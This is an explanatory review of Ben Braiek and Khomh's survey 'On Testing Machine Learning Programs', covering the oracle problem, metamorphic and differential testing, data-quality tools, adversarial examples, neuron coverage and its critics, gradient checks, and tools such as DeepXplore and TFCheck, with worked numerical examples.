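# "On Testing Machine Learning Programs" by Houssem Ben Braiek and Foutse Khomh

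## Why machine learning programs are hard to test: the problem up to 2018

*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), by Houssem Ben Braiek and Foutse Khomh, surveys techniques for finding faults in software that learns its behavior from data. Both authors worked in the SWAT Lab at Polytechnique Montréal. Khomh supervised Ben Braiek's master's thesis, *Towards Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2019), whose third chapter reworks the survey for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Ben Braiek completed a doctoral thesis on the same subject in 2022. The preprint dates from 5 December 2018, and the *Journal of Systems and Software* published the survey in 2020 (volume 164, article 110542), according to Polytechnique Montréal's publication list.

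By 2018, researchers had begun to apply methods from ordinary software testing to machine learning. Ben Braiek and Khomh wanted a single document that engineers could consult to choose among these methods.

### From data to trained model

A *machine learning (ML) program* is the code people write to prepare data, define a model, and fit the model to the data. Running it produces a *trained model*, a function that uses the parameter values set during training to turn new inputs into predictions.

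Suppose a decorator wants to use records of past jobs to predict how many days a new job will last. Someone first cleans the records by deleting duplicates and impossible values and converting everything to the same units. They then choose the features, which are the properties of a job that the model uses as input. Here the only feature is the number of rooms. The model is the formula days = w × rooms, where the unknown number w is the only parameter. A neural network is also a formula with parameters, but a much larger one. It consists of layers of small units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the parameters, and there may be millions of them.

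Training means finding good values for the parameters. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the recorded answers, for instance by adding up the squared errors. An optimizer repeatedly computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Engineers often add a regularization term to the loss, which penalizes complicated models to make it harder for them to memorize the examples. Hyperparameters are choices that stay fixed during training, such as the number of layers or the size of each step.

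Engineers split the records into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, compare hyperparameters on the validation set, and score the finished model on the test set, whose examples were not used in either earlier step.

That score is the traditional way to test a model. A software engineer also wants a test to show whether the program is correct. If a model scores 94% on its test set, the missing 6% may come from the difficulty of the task or from a mistake in the training code, and the score doesn't show which. Ben Braiek and Khomh add that the score is only as reliable as the test set, which often lacks the rare inputs that cause accidents.

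### Programs whose right answers nobody knows

Software testers faced this problem long before machine learning. A test usually runs a program on an input and compares the output with the correct one, so it needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is correct. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called programs with no practical oracle *non-testable*. People typically write such programs to find an answer they do not have. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the *oracle problem* as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behavior for a given input.

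In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the clear example of a program that returns the shortest path between two points in a network. Anyone can check that the path follows real connections, but in a large network, checking that no shorter path exists amounts to solving the problem again.

The oracle problem arises in two places in ML programs. The first is the trained model, whose correct output for a new input may be unknown. People have labeled the test set by hand, but not the inputs that arrive after release. Sometimes a person could label an input at a glance, for example by checking whether a picture contains a pedestrian, but labeling a million of them is expensive. In other cases nobody can know the right answer yet, as when a model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan.

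Training code is even harder to test. Its output is a set of parameter values, for which Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that no oracle exists. Suppose the decorator's records hold three jobs, in which one room took 2 days, two rooms took 3 and three rooms took 7. With squared errors, the slope of the loss is the sum, over the three jobs, of 2 × rooms × (w × rooms − days). An engineer who derives this by hand and drops the factor "rooms" gets code that still runs, moves w in a sensible direction and settles, but at w = 2.00 instead of about 2.07. The squared errors add up to 2.00 in the faulty version and 1.93 in the correct one, so someone looking only at the faulty model would not suspect a bug.

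In this toy case a textbook formula gives the best w, so an engineer could catch the mistake, but neural networks in general have no such formula. Their training also usually starts from random values and shuffles the data. Two runs of correct code can therefore end with different parameters, and a slightly worse result may be due to chance. Ben Braiek and Khomh warn that faults in computations with random numbers can persist indefinitely for this reason.

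In software testing, *coincidental correctness* means that a program contains an error but happens to pass every test. Ben Braiek argues that a neural network can contain such errors and still reach an acceptable overall accuracy. Practitioners had already encountered this problem. The introduction to a 2017 Software Engineering Daily podcast episode, *Machine Learning is Hard with Zayd Enam*, describes models that keep producing usable results despite a mistaken implementation, and notes that partial failures are generally harder to fix than complete ones.

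### Two substitutes for an oracle

A *pseudo-oracle* is an indirect check used in place of known correct answers. The survey draws on two, both of which are older than the testing of machine learning programs.

In *differential testing*, testers give the same input to several programs built for the same task and investigate where the results differ. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes its use at the computer maker DIGITAL, where testers fed machine-generated code to several compilers for the C programming language and treated every difference as a possible bug. The method uses computer time to save human effort. It also raises false alarms, because the C standard leaves some choices open and two compilers may differ while both are correct.

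Comparing two programs' results is only partly reliable as a test for machine learning. If a photograph has one correct label, two image classifiers that label it differently cannot both be right, so their disagreement is good evidence against at least one of the trained models. But two training programs that end with different weights may both be correct. Agreement proves little in either case, since models trained on the same flawed data can make the same mistakes.

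*Metamorphic testing* needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the sine function as an example. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), a program that returns clearly different values for the two inputs contains a fault. The tester can detect this without knowing the correct value of sin(x).

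Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method, apply it to shortest paths. If every connection runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must not change the distance. In their example, a program with a planted fault returns a distance of 34 between two points. The reversed query, together with queries for two halves of the route, exposes the fault.

They wanted to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. Another of their faulty programs searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly returns position 6. But when the same program searches for the neighboring numbers, 18 and 40, it reports that neither is in the list.

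A test can miss a fault if it checks the wrong relation. One obvious relation is that doubling all the recorded days should double w, but this holds for the decorator's faulty training code as well as the correct version, so the faulty code would pass. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem by combining edits that should not change an answer, such as adding a redundant clause to a problem, with edits that should change it, such as reversing a comparison. A model that ignores the conditions and repeats a memorized answer would pass if it were tested only with redundant clauses.

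### Where the survey locates the faults

Ben Braiek and Khomh attribute the difficulty to the fact that programmers ordinarily write the rules that govern a program's behavior, while in ML the training code infers them from examples. As a result, some of the most critical behavior has no complete specification and no source code to read. Sculley, Holt and colleagues had made the related point in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google, that people need ML in exactly those cases where they cannot express the behavior they want in program logic alone. If so, writing specifications more carefully will not solve the problem.

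Faults can enter through the data or the model. In both, a fault may be *conceptual*, meaning a wrong choice, or an *implementation* fault, meaning an error in the code that carries out the choice. In the data, keeping a feature that contributes nothing is a conceptual fault. Code from an abandoned experiment that is left in the data-preparation code and runs again in some unusual situation is an implementation fault. Sculley and colleagues illustrate the danger of leftover code with Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. In the model, a network too small for its task is a conceptual fault, and a wrongly coded gradient is an implementation fault.

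In practice, it can be hard to tell a fault in the code from a problem with the data. In *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, Enam describes a loss that fell as expected but occasionally jumped back up. The cause was code that failed to shuffle the training set correctly, although the symptom looked like a data problem.

Ben Braiek and Khomh also write that n potential faults in the data and m in the model give n × m possible fault locations once the data goes into the model, and more once someone implements the model as code. Ten data faults and eight model faults would make 80. But those 80 are pairs of one data fault and one model fault, which matter when both are present at once. An engineer hunting for a single fault has 10 + 8 = 18 places to look. The survey calls this growth "exponential", but doubling both numbers, to 20 and 16, only multiplies the pairs by four.

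Enam makes nearly the same argument and is clearer about what he counts. With four dimensions (algorithm, implementation, model and data) and n ways to go wrong in each, he gets n × n × n × n combinations, which is exponential in the number of dimensions. He described such dimensions on the podcast in February 2017, though the survey does not list his post in its references. Neither version uses measured values of n or m, so the count only illustrates the difficulty, which is real. A symptom depends on the data and the model together, so it is hard to rule out one as the cause while the other is in doubt. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

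The two accounts differ on the remedy. Ben Braiek and Khomh say that tweaking variables and watching the signals from a run is generally ineffective. Enam thinks signals such as plots of the loss on training and test data make the search manageable, even though each attempted fix may take hours or days to show a result. Enam seems closer to the truth, since Ben Braiek and Khomh themselves advise developers a few pages later to monitor internal variables during training for suspicious values.

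One conceptual fault, training on unrepresentative data, is especially hard to detect because the test set usually has the same flaw. Training minimizes the *empirical risk*, the average loss over the training examples, but people care about the *true risk*, the average loss over the inputs the model will receive in use. The two are close only if the examples represent reality, which Ben Braiek and Khomh say often can't be achieved. For example, suppose a classifier of road pictures is right 98% of the time on dry roads and 50% of the time in snow. If snow makes up 5% of the labeled pictures, the classifier scores 95.6% on its test set. In a region where snow makes up 40% of the pictures, it is right 78.8% of the time. Ben Braiek and Khomh add that a larger training set gives a better approximation, but that holds only for data from the right source, so another hundred thousand pictures of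 dry roads would not help.

### Three sources of error and a copied layer

For the code itself, Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt three sources of error that Weyuker identified in scientific software: the mathematical model, the program that implements it, and features of the machine such as rounding.

The decorator's missing factor is a mathematical error. Regularization can make this kind of error harder to spot. The penalty's gradient is simple, and if the penalty dominates the loss, the total gradient may look right while the part from the data is wrong. Checks that compare a derived gradient with a numerical estimate can miss the error for the same reason.

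Errors in the program often arise when engineers turn a formula into fast code. To use graphics processors, they rewrite the formula as operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several dimensions. An engineer who averages along the wrong dimension may still get plausible numbers.

Rounding errors arise because a computer stores each number with a limited set of digits. A classifier might assign the correct label a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A common loss function takes the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 115. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, 10⁻⁵⁰ rounds to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which further arithmetic can turn into the special value "not a number", so the failure is visible to anyone who looks at the loss.

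The survey's example of a copying mistake is much harder to notice. A developer who needs another layer copies the code for an existing one and forgets to change the weight and bias variables, so both layers use the same parameters. If each layer takes in 100 numbers and gives out 100, each should have 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases. The pair should therefore have 20,200 parameters, but the network has only 10,100. The program does not crash, because the shapes match. If the layers had different widths, the library would normally have stopped with an error. During training, each shared weight receives the sum of the gradients from the two places where it appears, and ends at a compromise between them. The loss still falls, and the network might reach 91% accuracy where the intended one would have reached 93%, but nobody has the intended one for comparison. The library can't treat shared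 weights as an error either, since some networks share them on purpose.

Ben Braiek and Khomh say that this error can go unnoticed for a long time. They cite no project in which it happened, so it is unclear how common it is. A developer could find it quickly by counting the parameters, but the accuracy score would give them little reason to do so.

Much of an ML program is not learning code. Developers who assemble ready-made library parts must write *glue code* to connect them, and the survey cites Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, as observing that glue can account for up to 95% of the code in certain ML programs. In their 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues wrote that a mature system "might" end up with at least 95% glue code and at most 5% ML code. That is a rough guess by experienced engineers, but the survey makes it sound like a finding. Glue code is mostly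 ordinary code. A tester can usually say what a routine that joins two tables or converts a date should return, so conventional tests work there.

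## How the survey sorts tests of data and trained models

Ben Braiek and Khomh sort testing techniques into three branches. One examines data, and the other two examine models, one for conceptual faults and the other for implementation faults.

| What the test examines | Faults it looks for | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Conceptual and implementation | Summary statistics, data-cleaning tools, a data linter, checks on the component that feeds batches to training |
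| Trained model | Conceptual | Black-box: adversarial examples. White-box: coverage of the network's neurons |
| Training code | Implementation | Numerical gradient checks, property-based testing, metamorphic testing, mutation testing, coverage-guided fuzzing, proof-based testing |

*Black-box* tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* tests also use the values inside it. Both kinds rely on the training code being correct, which an engineer usually can't assume. A coding mistake, such as an accidentally copied layer, can also make a network misclassify images, and a test of the trained model would show the misclassifications without identifying their cause.

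### Finding bad records

The simplest data tests compute counts, means, medians and most common values for each feature and compare them with what the engineer expects. If the decorator's records show an average of 40 rooms per job, something is wrong. The engineer then measures how much each feature contributes, for instance by retraining the model without it. Ben Braiek and Khomh add that every feature slows predictions, uses memory and makes the model depend on one more source of data, so a feature that improves accuracy only slightly may not be worth keeping.

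These checks are slow when they run many queries over a huge dataset. Krishnan and colleagues, whose work the survey reports, observed that statistical anomaly detection gets much worse as the number of features grows. One reason is that each added feature gives a good record another chance to be flagged. If each record has 1,000 independent features and a check flags the most extreme 0.1% of values in each, about 63% of good records will have at least one flagged value.

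Krishnan and colleagues built ActiveClean to clean data in stages while a model trains. It samples a batch of records that are probably dirty and shows them to the developer, who decides how to correct each one or removes it. ActiveClean then updates the model's parameters using the partly cleaned data and picks another batch, repeating this until it detects no more suspicious records.

Their later tool, BoostClean, also chooses the repairs. It has a library of detectors for outliers, missing values, wrong data types and text errors, and a library of simple repairs, such as replacing a value with the median or discarding the record. It trains a model for each candidate combination of detector and repair. It then uses boosting, which combines the weighted predictions of several weak models, to select the set of combinations that best predicts a collection of clean labels. On eight datasets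 with real errors, accuracy was 8 to 9 percentage points higher than with the best alternatives that did not combine models, so some of the gain may come from combining models rather than from cleaner data.

Ben Braiek and Khomh object that BoostClean needs a lot of computation and that its purely statistical choices are hard to evaluate on new data. The second objection seems more serious, because a repair can raise accuracy without being correct. If a test set of road pictures contains little snow, a rule that discards pale, low-contrast pictures as outliers might improve the score but make the model worse in winter.

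The data linter, by Hynes, Sculley and Terry, flags possible problems in a dataset, much as a code linter flags suspicious code before it runs. It examines summary statistics, individual values and column names to find problems such as malformed dates or numerical features on very different scales. For each problem it prints a warning, a suggested change and an example from the data, and a person decides whether to make the change.

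The last data tests concern the *data loader*, which divides the examples into small batches. Training updates the parameters after each batch. If the records are sorted by label, a batch may contain only one class, and the update pushes the model toward predicting that class for any input. The survey therefore recommends shuffling the records first, then checking a few examples to confirm that each input still has its own label.

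The survey's third recommendation for the loader is confusing. It is to "reduce class imbalance" so that class proportions stay close to those of the whole training set, but these are different goals. If 5% of the training pictures show snow, keeping the proportions means that about 5% of each batch shows snow, while reducing the imbalance means that more than 5% does.

### Black-box tests: adversarial examples

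An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model change its answer. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixels in a small image by a weight, adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. If the weights have an average size of 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 784 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3.92. An image that scored 3 now scores −0.92, although no person would notice the difference.

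For a neural network, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, then change each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Other methods rotate or shift the image, or try changes until one works. Text models have the same weakness. In an example from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

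The survey classifies all these methods as black-box testing, but only the trial-and-error methods fit its own definition. Computing gradients requires the network's weights, so Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, call attacks that do this white-box methods.

Ben Braiek and Khomh raise two objections to adversarial examples as tests. First, tiny perturbations may not represent the inputs a model will receive in use. Testers keep the changes tiny so they can be sure the original label still applies, whereas a person would have to check the label after a visible change. Second, attacks that don't use the network's structure leave much of its behavior untested, so the survey recommends white-box methods. But looking inside a network doesn't address the first objection, which arises because there is no oracle to give the correct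 label for a changed input. The white-box tools below can make visible changes because they also use pseudo-oracles.

### White-box tests: neuron coverage

Programmers measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by *code coverage*, the share of lines that the tests execute. This doesn't work for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same lines. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs executed 100% of the code of every network they tried, but activated at most 34% of its neurons. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead. For a set of test inputs T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, it is

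NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Take a layer of four neurons and two pictures:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Picture B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.25, picture A activates neurons 1 and 4 and picture B activates neurons 1 and 2. Together they cover three of the four, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 4 no longer counts and coverage falls to 50%. (The formula printed in the *DeepXplore* paper says "for all" inputs, which would count only neuron 1, but the experiments use "at least one".)

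DeepXplore, the tool, searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, and tries to raise coverage at the same time. It starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class c, such as a picture of a car. It picks one network j at random and one neuron n that no test has yet activated, and then changes the picture step by step, following the gradient, to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

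F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and the sum runs over every network except j. The output of the chosen neuron is f_n(x), and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. Suppose three networks all assign "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms come to 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to the input lowers the probability to 0.8 in two networks and to 0.3 in network j, the terms come to 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the search continues in that direction until the networks disagree.

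DeepXplore also allows only plausible changes. For pictures, it may brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a picture of a road but turned right, toward the guardrail, on a darker version. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 2,000 starting inputs each and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network.

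It is less clear that neuron coverage helped DeepXplore find them. On images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the search three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14%. They argue that the remaining cases were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image. A greater distance shows that the images had changed more. It doesn't show that the failures had different causes. Most of DeepXplore's success seems to come from differential testing.

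The tool can also find faults in the data. Pei and colleagues relabeled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, then trained one network on the altered set and another on the original. They generated images on which the two networks disagreed, then searched for the most similar training images, which identified 95.6% of the mislabeled images. However, an engineer who suspects bad labels would rarely have a network trained on a clean copy of the same data.

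*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for a second network. It takes pictures from a driving car and applies nine changes: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It keeps combinations of changes that activate new neurons. The oracle is a metamorphic relation, for example that a car should steer in much the same way when only the light changes. The tester has to decide how much the steering angle may vary, since even a careful human driver wouldn't hold exactly the same angle.

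The combined changes doubled neuron coverage on average compared with the original pictures, and Tian and colleagues found thousands of apparent errors in three networks that had done well in a public self-driving competition. They also found that changes in coverage correlate with changes in steering angle. This supports using coverage as a sign that the network is behaving differently, though not necessarily wrongly.

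Zhang and colleagues, who built DeepRoad, objected that drawing lines over a picture does not make realistic rain. They turned dry scenes into rainy or snowy ones with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

Other researchers kept the idea but made the measure stricter. DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, divides the range of values each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. It also counts values outside that range and tracks the most active neurons in each layer. DeepCT, from an overlapping group, counts combinations of neurons. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, each with four combinations of on and off, so pairs alone give 19,800 cases to cover. Ben Braiek and Khomh doubt that the method can handle large networks.

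Tests of safety-critical aviation software must show that each condition can change a decision on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this rule to pairs of neurons in neighboring layers. Two inputs cover a pair if changing from one input to the other switches the first neuron on or off, leaves the rest of its layer the same, and switches the second neuron too.

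### Does coverage find faults?

Ben Braiek and Khomh report that Sun and colleagues brought neuron coverage close to 100% with only 25 random MNIST images, which missed several kinds of incorrect behavior. If so, a tester who aimed for full coverage could stop after 25 images without having found those behaviors.

Other measurements of coverage on MNIST are lower. Pei and colleagues reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks with all 10,000 test images, and *NCCR* (2025), which used 1,000 images and networks of the same three designs, reports no coverage near 100%. The threshold probably explains much of the difference. Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs of each layer to lie between 0 and 1 and required more than 0.75, but the survey gives no threshold for the 25 images. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold, because changing the threshold can change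 the figure greatly. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, the same kind of test set covered 96.6% of the neurons in the language model Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.25, and 37.1% at 0.75.

Choosing a stricter threshold doesn't settle whether coverage is related to faults. The survey notes that DeepGauge's coverage measures rose when Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to a test set, and concludes that higher coverage could help to detect errors. But adding any new inputs can raise coverage, so the experiment needs a control.

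Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly and added either 5,000 altered texts that the model now got wrong or 5,000 altered texts that it still got right. In models that generate text one word at a time, the share of neurons pushed outside their training range rose by 22.1 percentage points when the misclassified texts were added and by 21.6 points when the correctly classified ones were. Across the measures and models, they put the extra coverage from errors at 0.32%. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much bigger ones, but it removes the main reason for the survey's optimism.

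Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues showed in 2020 that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and even coincide with finding fewer faults. More recent papers treat the matter as largely settled. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) calls neuron coverage less useful for judging test data, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) calls it less effective for deciding which inputs to test first. Both base these statements on earlier studies, so they show what researchers now believe but add no new evidence.

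The best argument for coverage is that it measures variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of real texts with sets made by lightly editing a few texts many times. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. It also gave higher scores to sets with a better balance of classes in 30 of 33 comparisons. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests slightly increased the number of adversarial examples, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction.

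The comparison of real and edited texts assumes that the edited sets are less varied, which is a weakness. Kim and colleagues had already criticized this design in an earlier study of images. They found that noisy copies of 100 random pictures produced nearly the same overall pattern of neuron activity as the full test set, so the copies may be quite varied in how they affect the network.

Kim and colleagues also argue that we should not expect a test set's coverage to equal its ability to find faults. A test set made up only of strange cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary behavior untested. They illustrate this with 101 *mutants*, versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. An ordinary test set detected 44 of them. A set with small adversarial changes that did not alter the original network's predictions detected 46. The difference is small, but it is enough to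 refute an earlier study's assumption that such a set must be weaker.

Replacing the threshold with a subtler measure creates other problems. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed *Neural Coverage*, or NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim and colleagues point out that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In 20 random orders of the same images, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

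Coverage may still be useful for finding gaps. If a whole layer barely activates during testing, an engineer has a reason to look for inputs that activate it, even though activating it proves nothing about correctness. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for finding such gaps, which reports several coverage measures together. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool that adds alternatives to coverage, including how far a test input differs from the training data and how many mutants a test set detects. It cites interviews in which practitioners said existing tools were hard to use, partly because each needs its own setup.

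Florian Tambon also raised these doubts in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2024), the doctoral thesis he wrote under Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol. He argues that methods borrowed from ordinary software testing may be unreliable for neural networks, because a network learns its logic instead of having a programmer write it. Tambon develops four frameworks, each for a different weakness in existing tests. One, RLMutation, adapts mutation testing to deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards.

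## How the survey sorts tests of training code, and what its authors built next

Ben Braiek and Khomh describe six kinds of test for training code, none of which requires the tester to know the correct parameter values.

### Gradient checks

Training works only if the code computes the right gradient. An engineer can estimate a slope without calculus by moving one parameter slightly in both directions and seeing how the loss changes:

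f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The function f(x) = x³ has a slope of 3 at x = 1. With a step h of 0.01, this centered formula gives (1.030301 − 0.970299) / 0.02 = 3.0001, while the one-sided formula, (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, gives 3.0301. Making h ten times smaller cuts the centered error about a hundredfold but the one-sided error only about tenfold.

The engineer then compares the numerical estimate, fₙ′, with the slope that the training code computes, fₐ′. The survey recommends the relative error:

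|fₐ′ − fₙ′| / max(|fₐ′|, |fₙ′|)

A gap of 0.001 is trivial if the slope is 100 but serious if the slope is 0.002, so a fixed limit on the gap would not work.

This check catches the decorator's missing factor. The faulty code settles at w = 2.00 because it computes a slope of 0 there. But the squared errors add up to 1.9814 at w = 2.01 and 2.0214 at w = 1.99, so the centered formula gives a slope of −0.04 / 0.02 = −2. The relative error is 1; with correct code it would be almost 0.

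Correct code can also fail the check. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and zero for all others. At an input of −0.001 its slope is 0, but with h = 0.01 the estimate is (0.009 − 0) / 0.02 = 0.45, because the step crosses the kink at zero. The survey's precautions come from course notes by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. He advises using only a few examples, which makes such crossings rarer, and computing in double precision. He accepts a relative error of 0.01 in a loss built from ten functions, since small errors accumulate, but not in a single smooth function.

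A gradient check compares the gradient with the loss as coded, so it can pass even if the loss is wrong or two layers share weights by accident. Modern libraries derive most gradients automatically, so the check is mainly useful for operations that engineers write by hand.

### Properties and relations that should hold

*Property-based testing* checks whether running code meets conditions that follow from theory. For instance, a classifier's probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. An untrained classifier with N classes should also give each class a probability of about 1/N, so its cross-entropy loss should start near −log(1/N), which is about 2.30 for ten classes. If the code adds up the losses of 32 examples instead of averaging them, the loss will start near 73.7.

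Another check is to turn off regularization and train on one or two examples per class. The loss should fall almost to zero, because so few examples are easy to memorize. A program that fails has a serious fault, but passing is only weak evidence that the code is correct. For example, the network with the accidentally copied layer still has 10,100 parameters, which should be enough to memorize 20 pictures and pass.

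The survey reports that Grosse and Duvenaud tested programs that draw random values from a complicated distribution by updating one variable at a time. Each update uses a conditional distribution, which must agree with the joint distribution of all the variables. For example, if the joint distribution makes "rain and a wet street" three times as probable as "no rain and a wet street", the code must make rain three times as probable as no rain when the street is wet. The tester compares probabilities because a test based on random draws could miss a mistake by chance.

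Metamorphic testing compares two runs of a program. Murphy, Kaiser and Hu applied it to machine learning in 2008, and Xie and colleagues later devised relations that should hold between two runs of a classifier. One relation involves adding an uninformative feature. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier labels a record by a vote among the most similar training records. If every record gains a feature with the value 7, the distances between records stay the same, so no prediction should change. Xie and colleagues used relations like this to find real defects in a classifier from Weka, a collection of machine learning programs.

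In his thesis, Ben Braiek gives detection rates from two studies. Xie and colleagues' relations revealed 90% of the faults a mutation tool had inserted into Weka. Dwarakanath and colleagues tested more complex programs, including a deep image classifier, and found 71% of the inserted faults. The programs, relations and mutation tools all differed, so the lower rate doesn't show that deep networks are harder to test.

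Both rates may also be a poor guide to real mistakes. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) object that these mutation tools randomly change things like arithmetic operators, whereas real training programs are short and consist largely of library calls. They add that a broken relation doesn't show the engineer where the fault is.

The decorator's faulty code passes the test of doubling the recorded days, and it would also pass if the tester reordered the jobs or entered each one twice.

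### Planted faults, fuzzing and proofs

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. DeepMutation, by Ma and colleagues, plants faults in the training data or the training code and trains a new model from each altered version. Because one training run can take days, DeepMutation can also change the weights or layers of a trained network directly. The tester then counts how many of these altered models, called mutants, the test set exposes. DeepMutation therefore rates test data, although the survey groups it with tests of training code.

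A low count does not always mean the test set is weak. Ben Braiek and Khomh later pointed out that some mutants perform as well as the original network or better, for instance when the planted "fault" removes a layer the task didn't need.

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, takes an input from a collection and changes it so slightly that its label should still apply. If the network's internal values are then far from any it has produced before, TensorFuzz adds the new input to the collection. It did better than random search at finding inputs that turned the loss into "not a number" and inputs on which a 16-bit copy of a network disagreed with the 32-bit original.

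Selsam, Liang and Dill went further and proved a program correct. They wrote a mathematical specification of what a machine learning program should compute, then used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to show that their code met it. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every input. But Ben Braiek and Khomh warn that it doesn't cover rounding, because the proof is based on exact numbers. A proved program could still take the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero. Fuzzing is useful here because it runs the program with its actual rounding.

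### The gaps the authors found

The abstract of the 2018 preprint says the paper offers directions for future research. The paper's conclusion lists none, but the matching chapter of Ben Braiek's thesis lists two.

One problem is how to find inputs that make a trained model fail. Methods that follow the gradient work well for changing pixels but can't find the best angle for rotating a picture, and random fuzzing searches without guidance. Ben Braiek proposed metaheuristics, which try many candidates and keep refining the promising ones. His tool DeepEvolution found more defects than TensorFuzz when he converted networks to a less precise number format. But it uses neuron coverage to guide the search, so the doubts about that measure also apply to DeepEvolution.

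The other gap is in testing training code. Most methods for testing models assume this code is correct, and Ben Braiek considered the existing property checks too coarse because they test little more than whether training does the minimum. He wanted checks that would also identify the faulty part. He and Khomh spent the next few years on this problem.

### TFCheck and NeuraLint

In *TFCheck*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) turned common advice about training into automatic checks for programs that use the TensorFlow library. TFCheck reads the network's parameters, neuron outputs and gradients between training steps. It warns, for example, if a layer's parameters never change, which may mean the developer forgot to connect the layer.

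Another check compares the average size of an update with the average size of the parameters:

−4 < log₁₀(average |update| / average |parameter|) < −1

If a layer's parameters average 0.5 and their updates average 0.005, the ratio of updates to parameters is 0.01 and its base-10 logarithm is −2, which is fine. If the updates average 0.1, the logarithm is about −0.7, so TFCheck warns that the layer is changing too fast.

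The thesis reports tests of TFCheck on four real faulty programs, seven mutants and four programs written for the tests. TFCheck raised a relevant warning for all 15. In one mutant, a changed operator in the loss function drove the loss to zero and would later have made it negative. The 15 warnings are weak evidence, because the four programs written for the tests imitated problems that TFCheck was designed to detect. The thesis also reports no tests on correct programs, so the results don't show how often TFCheck raises false alarms.

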